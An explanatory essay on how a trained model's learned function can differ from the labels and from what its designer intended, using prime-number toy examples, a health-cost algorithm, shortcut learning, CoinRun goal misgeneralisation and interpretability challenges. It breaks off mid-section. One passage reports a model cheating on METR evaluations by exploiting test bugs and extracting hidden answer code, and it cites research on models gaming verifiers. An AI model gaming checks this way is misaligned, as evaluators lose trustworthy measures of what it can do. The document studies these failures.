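# What a model has learned and what its designer meant it to compute

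## What is the difference between what a model learned and what it was meant to compute?

Machine learning is a way of producing software from examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, a designer gathers inputs, attaches an answer (a label) to each, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then take inputs that nobody has labelled. Email filters and credit scores are made this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks (the kind of model behind most current AI), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The designer writes the training procedure, but training produces the rule that the finished model follows, and usually nobody has read that rule.

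What a trained model computes can differ from what its designer wanted it to compute, even when every line of code is correct and the model passes every test the designer thought to run. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the standard theory of learning doesn't give them separate symbols.

### Three functions

A mathematical function assigns one output to each input in a set. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces machine learning with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. The newcomer samples some papayas and gives each papaya x a label y, which is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if it is not. The training set is a list of m such pairs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume that a "correct" labelling function f, unknown to the learner, produced the labels, so y = f(x) for every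 pair on the list. The learner has to produce a predictor h that can label any papaya.

The training error of h is the share of the m examples on which h(x) differs from the recorded label. Its true error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) for a papaya x drawn at random from the island. The learner can calculate the training error but not the true error, and the gap can be large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct a predictor that returns the recorded label for any papaya in the sample and 0 for all others. Its training error is zero for every sample, but in their example its true error is one half.

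Both rates compare h with the labels or with the source of the labels, not with what the newcomer wanted. This does no harm in the papaya story, because the person who tastes the fruit is also the person who wants tasty fruit. A diagram on a Caltech lecture slide by Abu-Mostafa also leaves out what the designer wanted. It includes an "unknown target function" f, a set of training examples, a learning algorithm, and a final hypothesis g that approximates f.

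When the labeller can make mistakes, or can answer a slightly different question from the one that matters, we need to distinguish three functions rather than two. The *intended function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the designer wants the system to compute. The *labelling function* is the mapping that produced the training labels. Learning theory calls this the "target function", which can mislead because it suggests somebody's aim. The *learned function* is the mapping that the trained model computes on every input it can take, including those nobody has tried.

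Suppose a designer wants a model to detect primes among the whole numbers from 2 to 20. The designer trains it on six examples, correctly labeling 3, 5 and 7 "yes" and 4, 6 and 8 "no". The rule "is it odd?" also fits all six, so training could produce a model that follows that rule instead. That model would have zero training error but would be wrong on three of the nineteen numbers, because it would reject 2, which is prime, and accept 9 and 15, which are not.

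Now suppose the designer also labels 9 and mistakenly marks it as prime. The labelling function then differs from the intended one, and "is it odd?" still fits every label.

| Number | Intended function: is it prime? | Labelling function: prime, but with 9 let in by mistake | Learned function: is it odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | yes | yes |
| 15 | no | no | yes |
| The other sixteen | all agree | all agree | all agree |

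Because of the slip, a model that computed primality perfectly would miss one of its seven training labels. Its true error, by the textbook's definition and with all nineteen numbers equally likely, would be 1/19, because its output for 9, though correct, differs from f's.

The table is also based on the assumption that the designer slipped only once. A designer with a bad habit, such as checking only whether 2 divides the number, would have produced the same seven labels, and that designer's labelling function also gives "yes" for 15. So an outsider has to infer even the labelling function.

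*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, draws a similar three-way division. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, the *design specification* is the proxy that the designer builds in, and the *revealed specification* is what the deployed system observably does. These match the three functions closely but not exactly, because a design specification can be a reward formula with no labels in it, and observed behaviour covers only the inputs the system has received so far.

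One of their cases is a tool that Amazon developed to rate résumés from one to five stars. The engineers wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but they trained the model on résumés of people the company had hired in the past, so the data gave high ratings to people who resembled earlier hires. The model came to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". (Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.) By the textbook's measure, the learning may have gone rather well, because the model picked up the pattern in the labels, but that pattern was not the one the engineers wanted. With the six correctly labelled numbers, by contrast, the labels are fine, and the learned function goes wrong as soon as it is applied outside the training set.

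### One function, many programs

Knowing which function a model has learned doesn't tell us how the model computes it. A *program* is a step-by-step procedure that computes a function, and different programs can compute the same one. *The Lambda Calculus* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012), an entry on a notation for functions used in logic and computer science, distinguishes functions as sets of input–output pairs from functions as rules. The expressions x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 give the same set of pairs, but they are different rules because the first adds once and the second adds and then subtracts.

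One program for identifying the primes up to 20 uses trial division. It divides the number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and outputs "prime" if none divides it evenly. In this range, it divides by at most 2, 3 and 4, and the division by 4 is redundant. Another program looks up the number in a table of nineteen stored answers. The two programs agree on every number from 2 to 20, so they compute the same function on that range.

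The two programs behave differently when somebody damages or extends them. Corrupting one entry in the table changes one answer, while deleting the division by 3 from the trial division program changes the answers for both 9 and 15. Trial division also returns the right answer for 23, which is outside the range, but the table has no entry for it. Anyone who expects to modify a model, or to use it on inputs its designer did not foresee, therefore has a reason to care about the program as well as the function.

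A lookup table isn't necessarily a failure to learn, because whether a model computes the right function is separate from whether it does so compactly or intelligibly. The nineteen-entry table computes the intended function exactly. The memorising papaya predictor is in effect a table with a default, and it computes the wrong function because the default is wrong.

### What an investigator can find out

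*Black-box access* means being able to see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. An investigator with black-box access to the prime detector can determine the whole learned function by entering all nineteen numbers and recording the answers, but can't determine which program the model uses, because trial division and the table give the same nineteen answers. Nobody can feed an image classifier every possible image, so for a realistic model the investigator sees only a sample of the learned function and has to guess the rest.

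Barez and colleagues claim that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. (A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data but is not the rule the designer wanted, such as "is it odd?") Taken strictly, the claim is too strong, because if two models agree on every possible input, neither can be more brittle than the other, at least until someone edits or retrains them. The claim does hold for models that behave identically *on the tests*, so a tester who sees only the test results can't tell which model relies on shortcuts.

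A *mechanistic explanation* is an account of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Barez and colleagues require researchers doing this kind of work to examine the internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a component off and observing how the output changes. In the prime detector, a researcher might find a component that tracks whether the input is even, flip it, and see the answer flip. That would identify the program. The explanation would also cover untested inputs. If evenness is the only thing that affects the output, the model must be wrong on 2, 9 and 15, even if nobody has tried them. But it is difficult to show that nothing else affects the output. Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations are often incomplete, because researchers can find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

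However, the finding doesn't establish that evenness is the wrong thing to track. The model detects odd numbers flawlessly. When Barez and colleagues complain that "models can learn the wrong mechanisms", the word "wrong" depends on what the designer intended, which no one can determine from the mechanism alone.

One could hold that to interpret a model is to recover this missing item, the function that its designers built it to represent. We can call this the *target-function view*, though no established school goes by that name. On this view, an investigator who opens the detector and reports "it checks for oddness" has described the model but not yet interpreted it. The interpretation would be "it is a prime detector, and a poor one". Asking what a system was meant to compute is reasonable, and engineers often ask it about each other's code. But primality may appear nowhere in the network,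 and the evidence for it may have to come from the designer's notes, the choice of examples, or the job that people give the detector (what makes one function the intended one is a hard problem of its own). "Built to represent" is also ambiguous. With the mislabelled 9 in the data, the function behind the labels differs from the function the designer wanted, and a holder of the view has to say which of them an interpretation should recover.

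### Why people want interpretations

The question of purpose arguably lies behind much of the demand for interpretations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found them diverse and sometimes discordant. What they shared was that the demand arises when the formal objective of training, good predictions on a test set, does not match the real consequences of using the model. He argues that the usual scores need only the model's predictions and the correct labels, so if people who have those scores still want an interpretation, the scores must leave out something they care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, but designers typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly.

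The labelling function can differ from the intended one even when every label is true. Lipton also retells the case of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. But someone deciding whom to treat first needs to know the risk without that extra care, and a hospital that acted on the model's predictions would withdraw the treatment that had made them accurate.

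Lipton's argument doesn't fit everyone who studies models. Barez and colleagues list scientific curiosity among the motives, along with the hope of learning from a model that has found solutions in chess or Go that its developers did not anticipate. Those researchers mainly want to know what the model learned, and they welcome any departure from what its developers expected. The argument better explains why people who *deploy* models want to look inside them. It also exposes a gap in the methods, which Lipton sorts into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). Neither question is about what the model should have computed, although by his own account much of the trouble starts there.

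In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in how a problem is formally stated, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. For example, a bank may want a "fair" loan classifier but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. A clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanation is unnecessary where mistakes do little harm or where long use has shown that a system can be trusted, and they give the sorting of post by postal code as an example.

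By that standard, the prime detector hardly needs interpreting, because primality has an exact definition and a designer can check all nineteen answers in a minute. "Strong candidate" and "fair decision" have no such definition. A model can violate the intention behind them, but nobody can write that intention as a function and compare the model with it. An explanation gives a person a chance to recognise a bad rule without being able to state the good one. This doesn't establish how often people succeed, and Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be both plausible and misleading.

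The design also determines what kind of repair a disappointing model needs. A model that departs from its design, whether that is a formula, a piece of pseudocode or a document, needs debugging, while one that follows its design and still does poorly needs a better design. The model trained with the mislabelled 9 needs debugging, because the design assumed correct labels and one of them was false. The model trained on the six correct labels has no bug. The designer had specified only that the procedure find a rule that fits the data, and it did, so the remedy is a better training set, perhaps one that includes 2, 9 and 15 with the right labels. Yet the two models could have exactly the same parameters, detecting odd numbers and getting 9 wrong, so an engineer who had only the models could not tell which of them had a bug.

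## Why can a model fit its data and still compute something else?

A trained model can differ from what its designer intended in two ways. The labelling function may differ from the intended function, as when Amazon's engineers treated past hires as strong candidates. The learned function may also differ from the labelling function, as when a model trained on six correctly labelled numbers detects odd numbers instead of primes.

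A model can have both gaps at once. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't help with the first gap, because the new labels have the same fault as the old ones, and fitting them better only brings the model closer to the wrong function. More examples can close the second gap, but only if they include inputs on which the competing rules give different answers.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

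American health care provides an unusually well-documented case of the first gap. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

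The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically put forward for enrolment anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred anyone above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

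The algorithm did not take race as an input. The problem was its label, the patient's total medical spending over the following year. The algorithm forecast spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care and distrust between patients and doctors. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of spending makes Black patients look healthier than they are. The learned function closely matched the labelling function, but neither was a good measure of medical need.

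According to the researchers' abstract, a correction would raise the share of Black patients in the group that the system put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't available when an algorithm makes its predictions. Their second exercise is a better guide to the effect of changing the label. They trained new predictors that differed only in the label and tested them on the third of the data that they had kept out of training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the riskiest 3% of patients according to the predictor of total costs, and 26.7% according to the predictor of chronic conditions.

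The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. They left the rest of the training process alone, so the drop is good evidence that the fault was in the labels.

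Cost was a reasonable choice of label. Insurers record it carefully, sicker patients generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Somebody has to notice that it's the wrong quantity and have a better one available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which returns to the same case, tests AEquity, a tool meant to help people notice such problems. The tool's developers report that it could pick out the least biased of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. But it chooses among labels that people have already collected, so if the health system had recorded only costs, the tool would have had nothing to compare them with.

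The same gap can appear when people score a finished model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent by its "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had previously run on the same kind of set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends enormously on how one treats such runs.

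| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | beyond 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Only the scoring rule differs, and it acts as a labelling function. An automatic scorer records whether the submission passed, while METR wants to know whether the model can do the task by legitimate means. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

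METR only measured models, but developers also train them against automatic checkers, and a flaw in the checker can then shape what a model learns. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines this kind of training and reports systematic, reproducible shortcuts on a benchmark where a model must infer the logical rule that sorts a set of toy trains. The evidence so far is narrow because it comes from one benchmark, and the controlled training experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

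### How many functions fit the data?

Even if every label is right, a model can fit the data and still compute something other than what its designer meant. For the prime detector, we can count the functions that fit. A yes/no function on the nineteen whole numbers from 2 to 20 has nineteen answers, so there are 2^19 = 524,288 such functions. Six labels fix six of the answers and leave thirteen free, so 2^13 = 8,192 functions fit the data perfectly.

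Of the 8,192 candidates, one is primality, another is oddness, and most of the rest follow no recognizable pattern. For any unlabelled number, half the candidates give "yes" and half give "no", so the count alone gives no reason to prefer either answer. Each further label halves the number of candidates, so the designer can narrow them to one only by labelling all nineteen numbers, which leaves nothing to predict.

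Several functions can fit the same data equally well, a problem called *underdetermination*. It gets much worse with realistic inputs. Even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. A million labelled pictures would leave the labels of almost all the others open.

Averaged over all 8,192 candidates, every learning method does exactly as well on the thirteen unlabelled numbers as tossing a coin. Whatever a method guesses for a number, half of the candidates agree with it, so on average it gets 6.5 of the thirteen right. This is an example of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in general form in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the result for yes/no problems: averaged over all of them, every learner has an accuracy of 50% on examples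 it has not seen.

Machine learning does better than that in practice, so one of the theorem's assumptions must not hold in the world. The likely one is the averaging, which gives every possible labelling the same weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, the training data can't be evidence about the remaining labels, which leads to the theorem's pessimistic conclusion.

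Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw. They measure the difference with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. Almost no strings can be compressed much. Among strings of a given length, at most one in about half a million has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself, but real datasets and their labels compress well. The researchers also show that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured number sequences that short expressions could generate, and so did untrained language models with random parameters. Networks designed for images also worked on tables of data unrelated to images, such as airline delays, once the researchers had rearranged the tables as pictures.

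A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that also fit the data, and it determines which of them the method learns. A bias towards simple functions would work rather well for the prime detector. Oddness is simpler than primality, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule consistent with the six labels will stop at oddness. That rule gets ten of the thirteen unlabelled numbers right, and only 378 of the 8,192 candidates do at least that well. A good inductive bias therefore makes the learned function a good guess, but not necessarily the intended function.

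One can see the same limit in the mathematics. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard bound on the true error R(h) of a learned function h, in terms of its training error R̂(h), the number of training examples n, and the length K(h) in bits of the shortest program for h (in a slightly restricted programming language). With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

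If a 100-bit program fits 10,000 examples without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most about 6%. True error here means how often the program disagrees with the labelling function on inputs from the same source as the training data. This guarantee explains why it is sensible to prefer short programs, but it applies to any short rule that fits the examples, including one the designer would reject.

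### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. People go by shape, but the network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

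The network could not have learned from the pictures that shape was the intended feature, because nothing in them favours shape over location. Its architecture decided which feature it used. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own separate connections. They note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the picture, would have prevented this shortcut. Even with the same data and labels, this different inductive bias would have ruled out location, although it might still have let the network count white pixels.

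The real cases in their review have the same structure. One network appeared to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The labels were correct, but the network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and it used the fact that pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Animals can do this too. Rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls turned out to be smelling the paint.

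These examples date from 2020 or earlier and mostly concern image classifiers. For language models, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models rely on accidental associations between a text's grammatical form and its subject area. The study couldn't confirm that two of the larger models it tested, GPT-4o and Llama-4, had trained on the data containing the association, so it calls those results speculative. It did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) finds that similar associations in training text lead models to make false statements consistently and with high confidence. These errors persist in larger models, and the usual methods for detecting fabricated answers miss them because those methods often look for signs of uncertainty.

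Reasoning models have not made the problem go away. In August 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) described what it calls solution hacking, in which a language model reaches the correct answer to a hard science question by an invalid route that bypasses the reasoning the question was supposed to test. When the researchers took measures against this, the accuracy of frontier models fell, though by differing amounts. (One could just as well file this case under the first gap. The benchmark gives marks for the final answer, and its designers care about the reasoning.)

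### Equal scores, different models

If a shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns may depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the same source that the designer kept out of training.

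A model may learn a shortcut because it predicts better than the intended rule. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that they suspect is cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. The ink reflects some of the doctor's judgement, so a network that ignored it would make worse predictions on photographs like those. We should therefore expect every well-trained network to use the ink, and retraining on the same photographs would not fix the failure. In an underspecified problem, the shortcut and the intended rule predict equally well, so networks with identical training can learn different rules.

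For example, in a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. At the start of an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Setting β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does setting β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data. But at the peak, the first pair has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

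They then showed the same thing with real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the usual test images, the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

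The copies also disagreed about individual pictures. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary test images and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Copies of a larger and more accurate model disagreed less, on 9.4% and 25.3%, but their rate of disagreement still more than doubled on the unusual photographs.

Some of the differences had social significance. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, again varying only the random seeds. All of them did about equally well on the test. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, the correlation between a version's judgements and the actual proportion of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The results for a classifier of skin conditions were less clear. Its accuracy on some skin types varied more from copy to copy than its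 overall accuracy did, but for one of the two types that stood out, the researchers could not rule out sampling noise.

These networks are all old, so we can't assume the numbers apply to current models, but the reason for the variation still does. When several solutions get the same training score, something else must determine which one the network learns, and in these experiments it was an arbitrary number.

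### The agent that ran past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, the designer supplies a reward instead of labels, and training adjusts an agent to collect more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

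They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a badly chosen reward, which an agent can score well on while doing something unwanted. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on a reward that correctly describes what its designers wanted. If we treat the reward like the labels, a badly chosen reward belongs to the first gap and goal misgeneralisation to the second.

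A raw score can make an agent seem to pursue a goal it hasn't learned. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with coins in random places, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because any agent that runs through a level will bump into the coin fairly often. According to the study, the remaining difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

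The agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall". To tell which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But another part of the system, the critic, had learned something different. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether there was a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to those values. So training on one reward had produced two different substitutes for it in the same system.

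This is a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret a model by recovering the function it was built to represent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) trained CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. They found that agents using methods based on their internal state asked only after they had already gone wrong. Further investigation suggests that the internal state does not represent the coin. If so, an investigator could understand such a network perfectly without learning that the agent was meant to reach the coin.

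In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. The training levels contained only yellow lines, so they fit both goals.

More varied training helps considerably. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent could cope with coins anywhere. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary. *Minimax regret* requires less of this knowledge because it selects training levels where the agent falls furthest short of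 the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this method to the problem. It also checks that when its agents do badly, they are mostly pursuing a substitute goal rather than acting incompetently, so newer experiments still produce the same failure.

### Why a held-out test misses both gaps

The standard check on a trained model is to split the labelled examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is a good way to catch memorisation, because a predictor that merely stores the training labels, like the one for papayas, will fail on fruit it hasn't seen. Fresh questions can also expose memorisation in language models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent questions kept private.

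The check can't reveal the first gap because the same process labelled the training and test sets. If cost stands for need in both, a model that predicts cost perfectly gets a perfect score. The test can even give the better model a lower score. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the patients whom the cost predictor ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while those whom the illness predictor ranked highest accounted for only 12.1%. Anyone who judged the two models by cost, the original label, would have kept the cost predictor, even though it passed over more of the sick.

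The second gap comes from the inputs. Stars and moons appear in the same corners in the test set as in the training set, so judging by location and judging by shape get the same score. Even if the source contains some inputs on which two rules disagree, they may be too rare to matter. If the rules disagree on one input in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A much larger test set would contain some and estimate the score more precisely, but the shortcut would lose only about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

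A more revealing test has to use something the training source lacks. D'Amour and colleagues list three kinds of "stress test": scoring subgroups separately, changing the conditions under which the inputs arise, and altering a single input in one respect to see whether the output changes. All three require the tester to decide beforehand which differences should matter, so the information about the intended function comes from the tester. Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars because they already knew that location was irrelevant, and METR arrived at 11.3 hours because its staff had a view about what counts as cheating.

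Such tests don't require access to a model's internals. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* used one to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which it could study only as black boxes. But the paper acknowledges that its method can't determine whether a shortcut is explicitly present in a model's reasoning or emerges less directly. Finding out would require examining the model's internals.

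## Can a hidden labelling rule be read off a trained network?

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, set a public test of how much people can learn from a network's internals. He wrote two secret labelling programs, trained a small network on the labels from each, and published the networks. To win, a competitor had to send him the program and a mechanistic explanation of how the network did its task. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to produce such explanations, often pick tasks that suit their methods. Competitors could not do this in his challenge because he set the tasks.

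Competitors in Casper's challenges only had to work back from the learned function to the labelling function. The labels had no practical use, so competitors didn't have to ask what a designer really wanted. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge outright. On the second, they explained most of what the network did but argued that nobody could extract the labelling program from it, and Casper declared the challenge solved with a qualification.

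### Distance from a handwritten 1

The first network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper's program compared each image with one reference image, a handwritten 1, using the *L1 distance*, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness. The program gave the label 1 to images at a small or large distance and 0 to those at a medium distance. The network matched these labels on 95.58% of the test images. Competitors had the network and the images, but not the labels. Casper also told them the accuracy, said that one sentence could describe the rule, and showed them the reference image without explaining its role.

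Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with a layer of 200 neurons just before the output. They plotted each image's 200 activations in two dimensions using *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms. They then generated an image for each neuron that would activate it strongly. Many of these images looked like a 1 or the negative of a 1. When they added Casper's reference image to the plot, it was at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other.

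After some trial and error, they found a formula that subtracts ½ from each pixel of the reference image, multiplies each result by the corresponding pixel of the new image, and adds up the products. The label is 0 if this score falls in a middle band and 1 otherwise. The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

It doesn't mention distance, but it is almost the same rule as Casper's. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every pixel c of the reference image is either 0 or 1. For a pixel x of the new image, the difference |x − c| is x when c = 0 and 1 − x when c = 1. In both cases it equals c − 2x(c − ½), so summing over the pixels gives

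L1 distance = (sum of c) − 2 × score.

The sum of c is the same for every image, so a middle band of scores is also a middle band of distances. The match is approximate because MNIST images contain some grey pixels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found a different program that computes nearly the same function, and Casper accepted it.

They also concluded that, of the 200 neurons, 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. Holding the 48 at their lowest activation reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resembled the 1 but barely changed it on images that resembled the negative.

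Casper calls this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regrets showing the reference image. That hint let one person find the labelling function by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used the hint, though Casper is confident they would have succeeded without it. That is plausible, because the neurons already suggested a 1, but it can no longer be tested.

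They also couldn't tell from the network whether they had found the right rule. They chose their formula because it matched the network's labels, the only ones they had, so their evidence was about the learned function. They found out that the formula also described the labelling function when Casper confirmed it.

Other small image networks have been harder to explain. Researchers writing in Anthropic's online interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, report that they failed to understand MNIST networks with a hidden layer and eventually switched to language models. Casper's rule may have been unusually easy to spot because it compares every image with a single template, and a template is visible in a picture of what activates a neuron.

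### A rule for pairs of numbers

The second program labels the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to 112. It keeps a running total z, and the table shows how z changes as the program runs on two neighbouring pairs.

| Step | z for (30, 20) | z for (30, 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If x² < 200√y, add 3 | 0, because 900 is more than 894.4 | 3, because 900 is less than 916.5 |
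| If y² < 600√x, subtract 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result | −3, because 164 leaves 4 | 0 |
| If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Output 0 if z < 0, otherwise 1 | **0** | **1** |

The labels differ because 30² lies between 200√20 and 200√21. If we draw the pairs as a grid with one row for each x, the two inequalities with square roots produce curved boundaries between 0s and 1s, and y < 133 − x produces a straight one. The remainder depends only on x and varies irregularly from row to row, so it adds horizontal bars at uneven intervals.

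Casper trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the pairs and reported 97.27% accuracy on the other half. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who didn't know which pairs were in which half, measured 98.6% accuracy on all of them, which means the network gets about 180 pairs wrong. Casper had published pictures of the true and learned labels, so competitors could see the correct label for every pair, but the program that generated those labels was secret.

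### Two filters and an AND

The transformer reads x, y and a constant marker, and outputs its answer at the marker's position. Information about x and y can reach that position only through *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions. The model has eight attention heads, each of which determines how much to take from each position. A layer of 1,024 neurons then processes the result.

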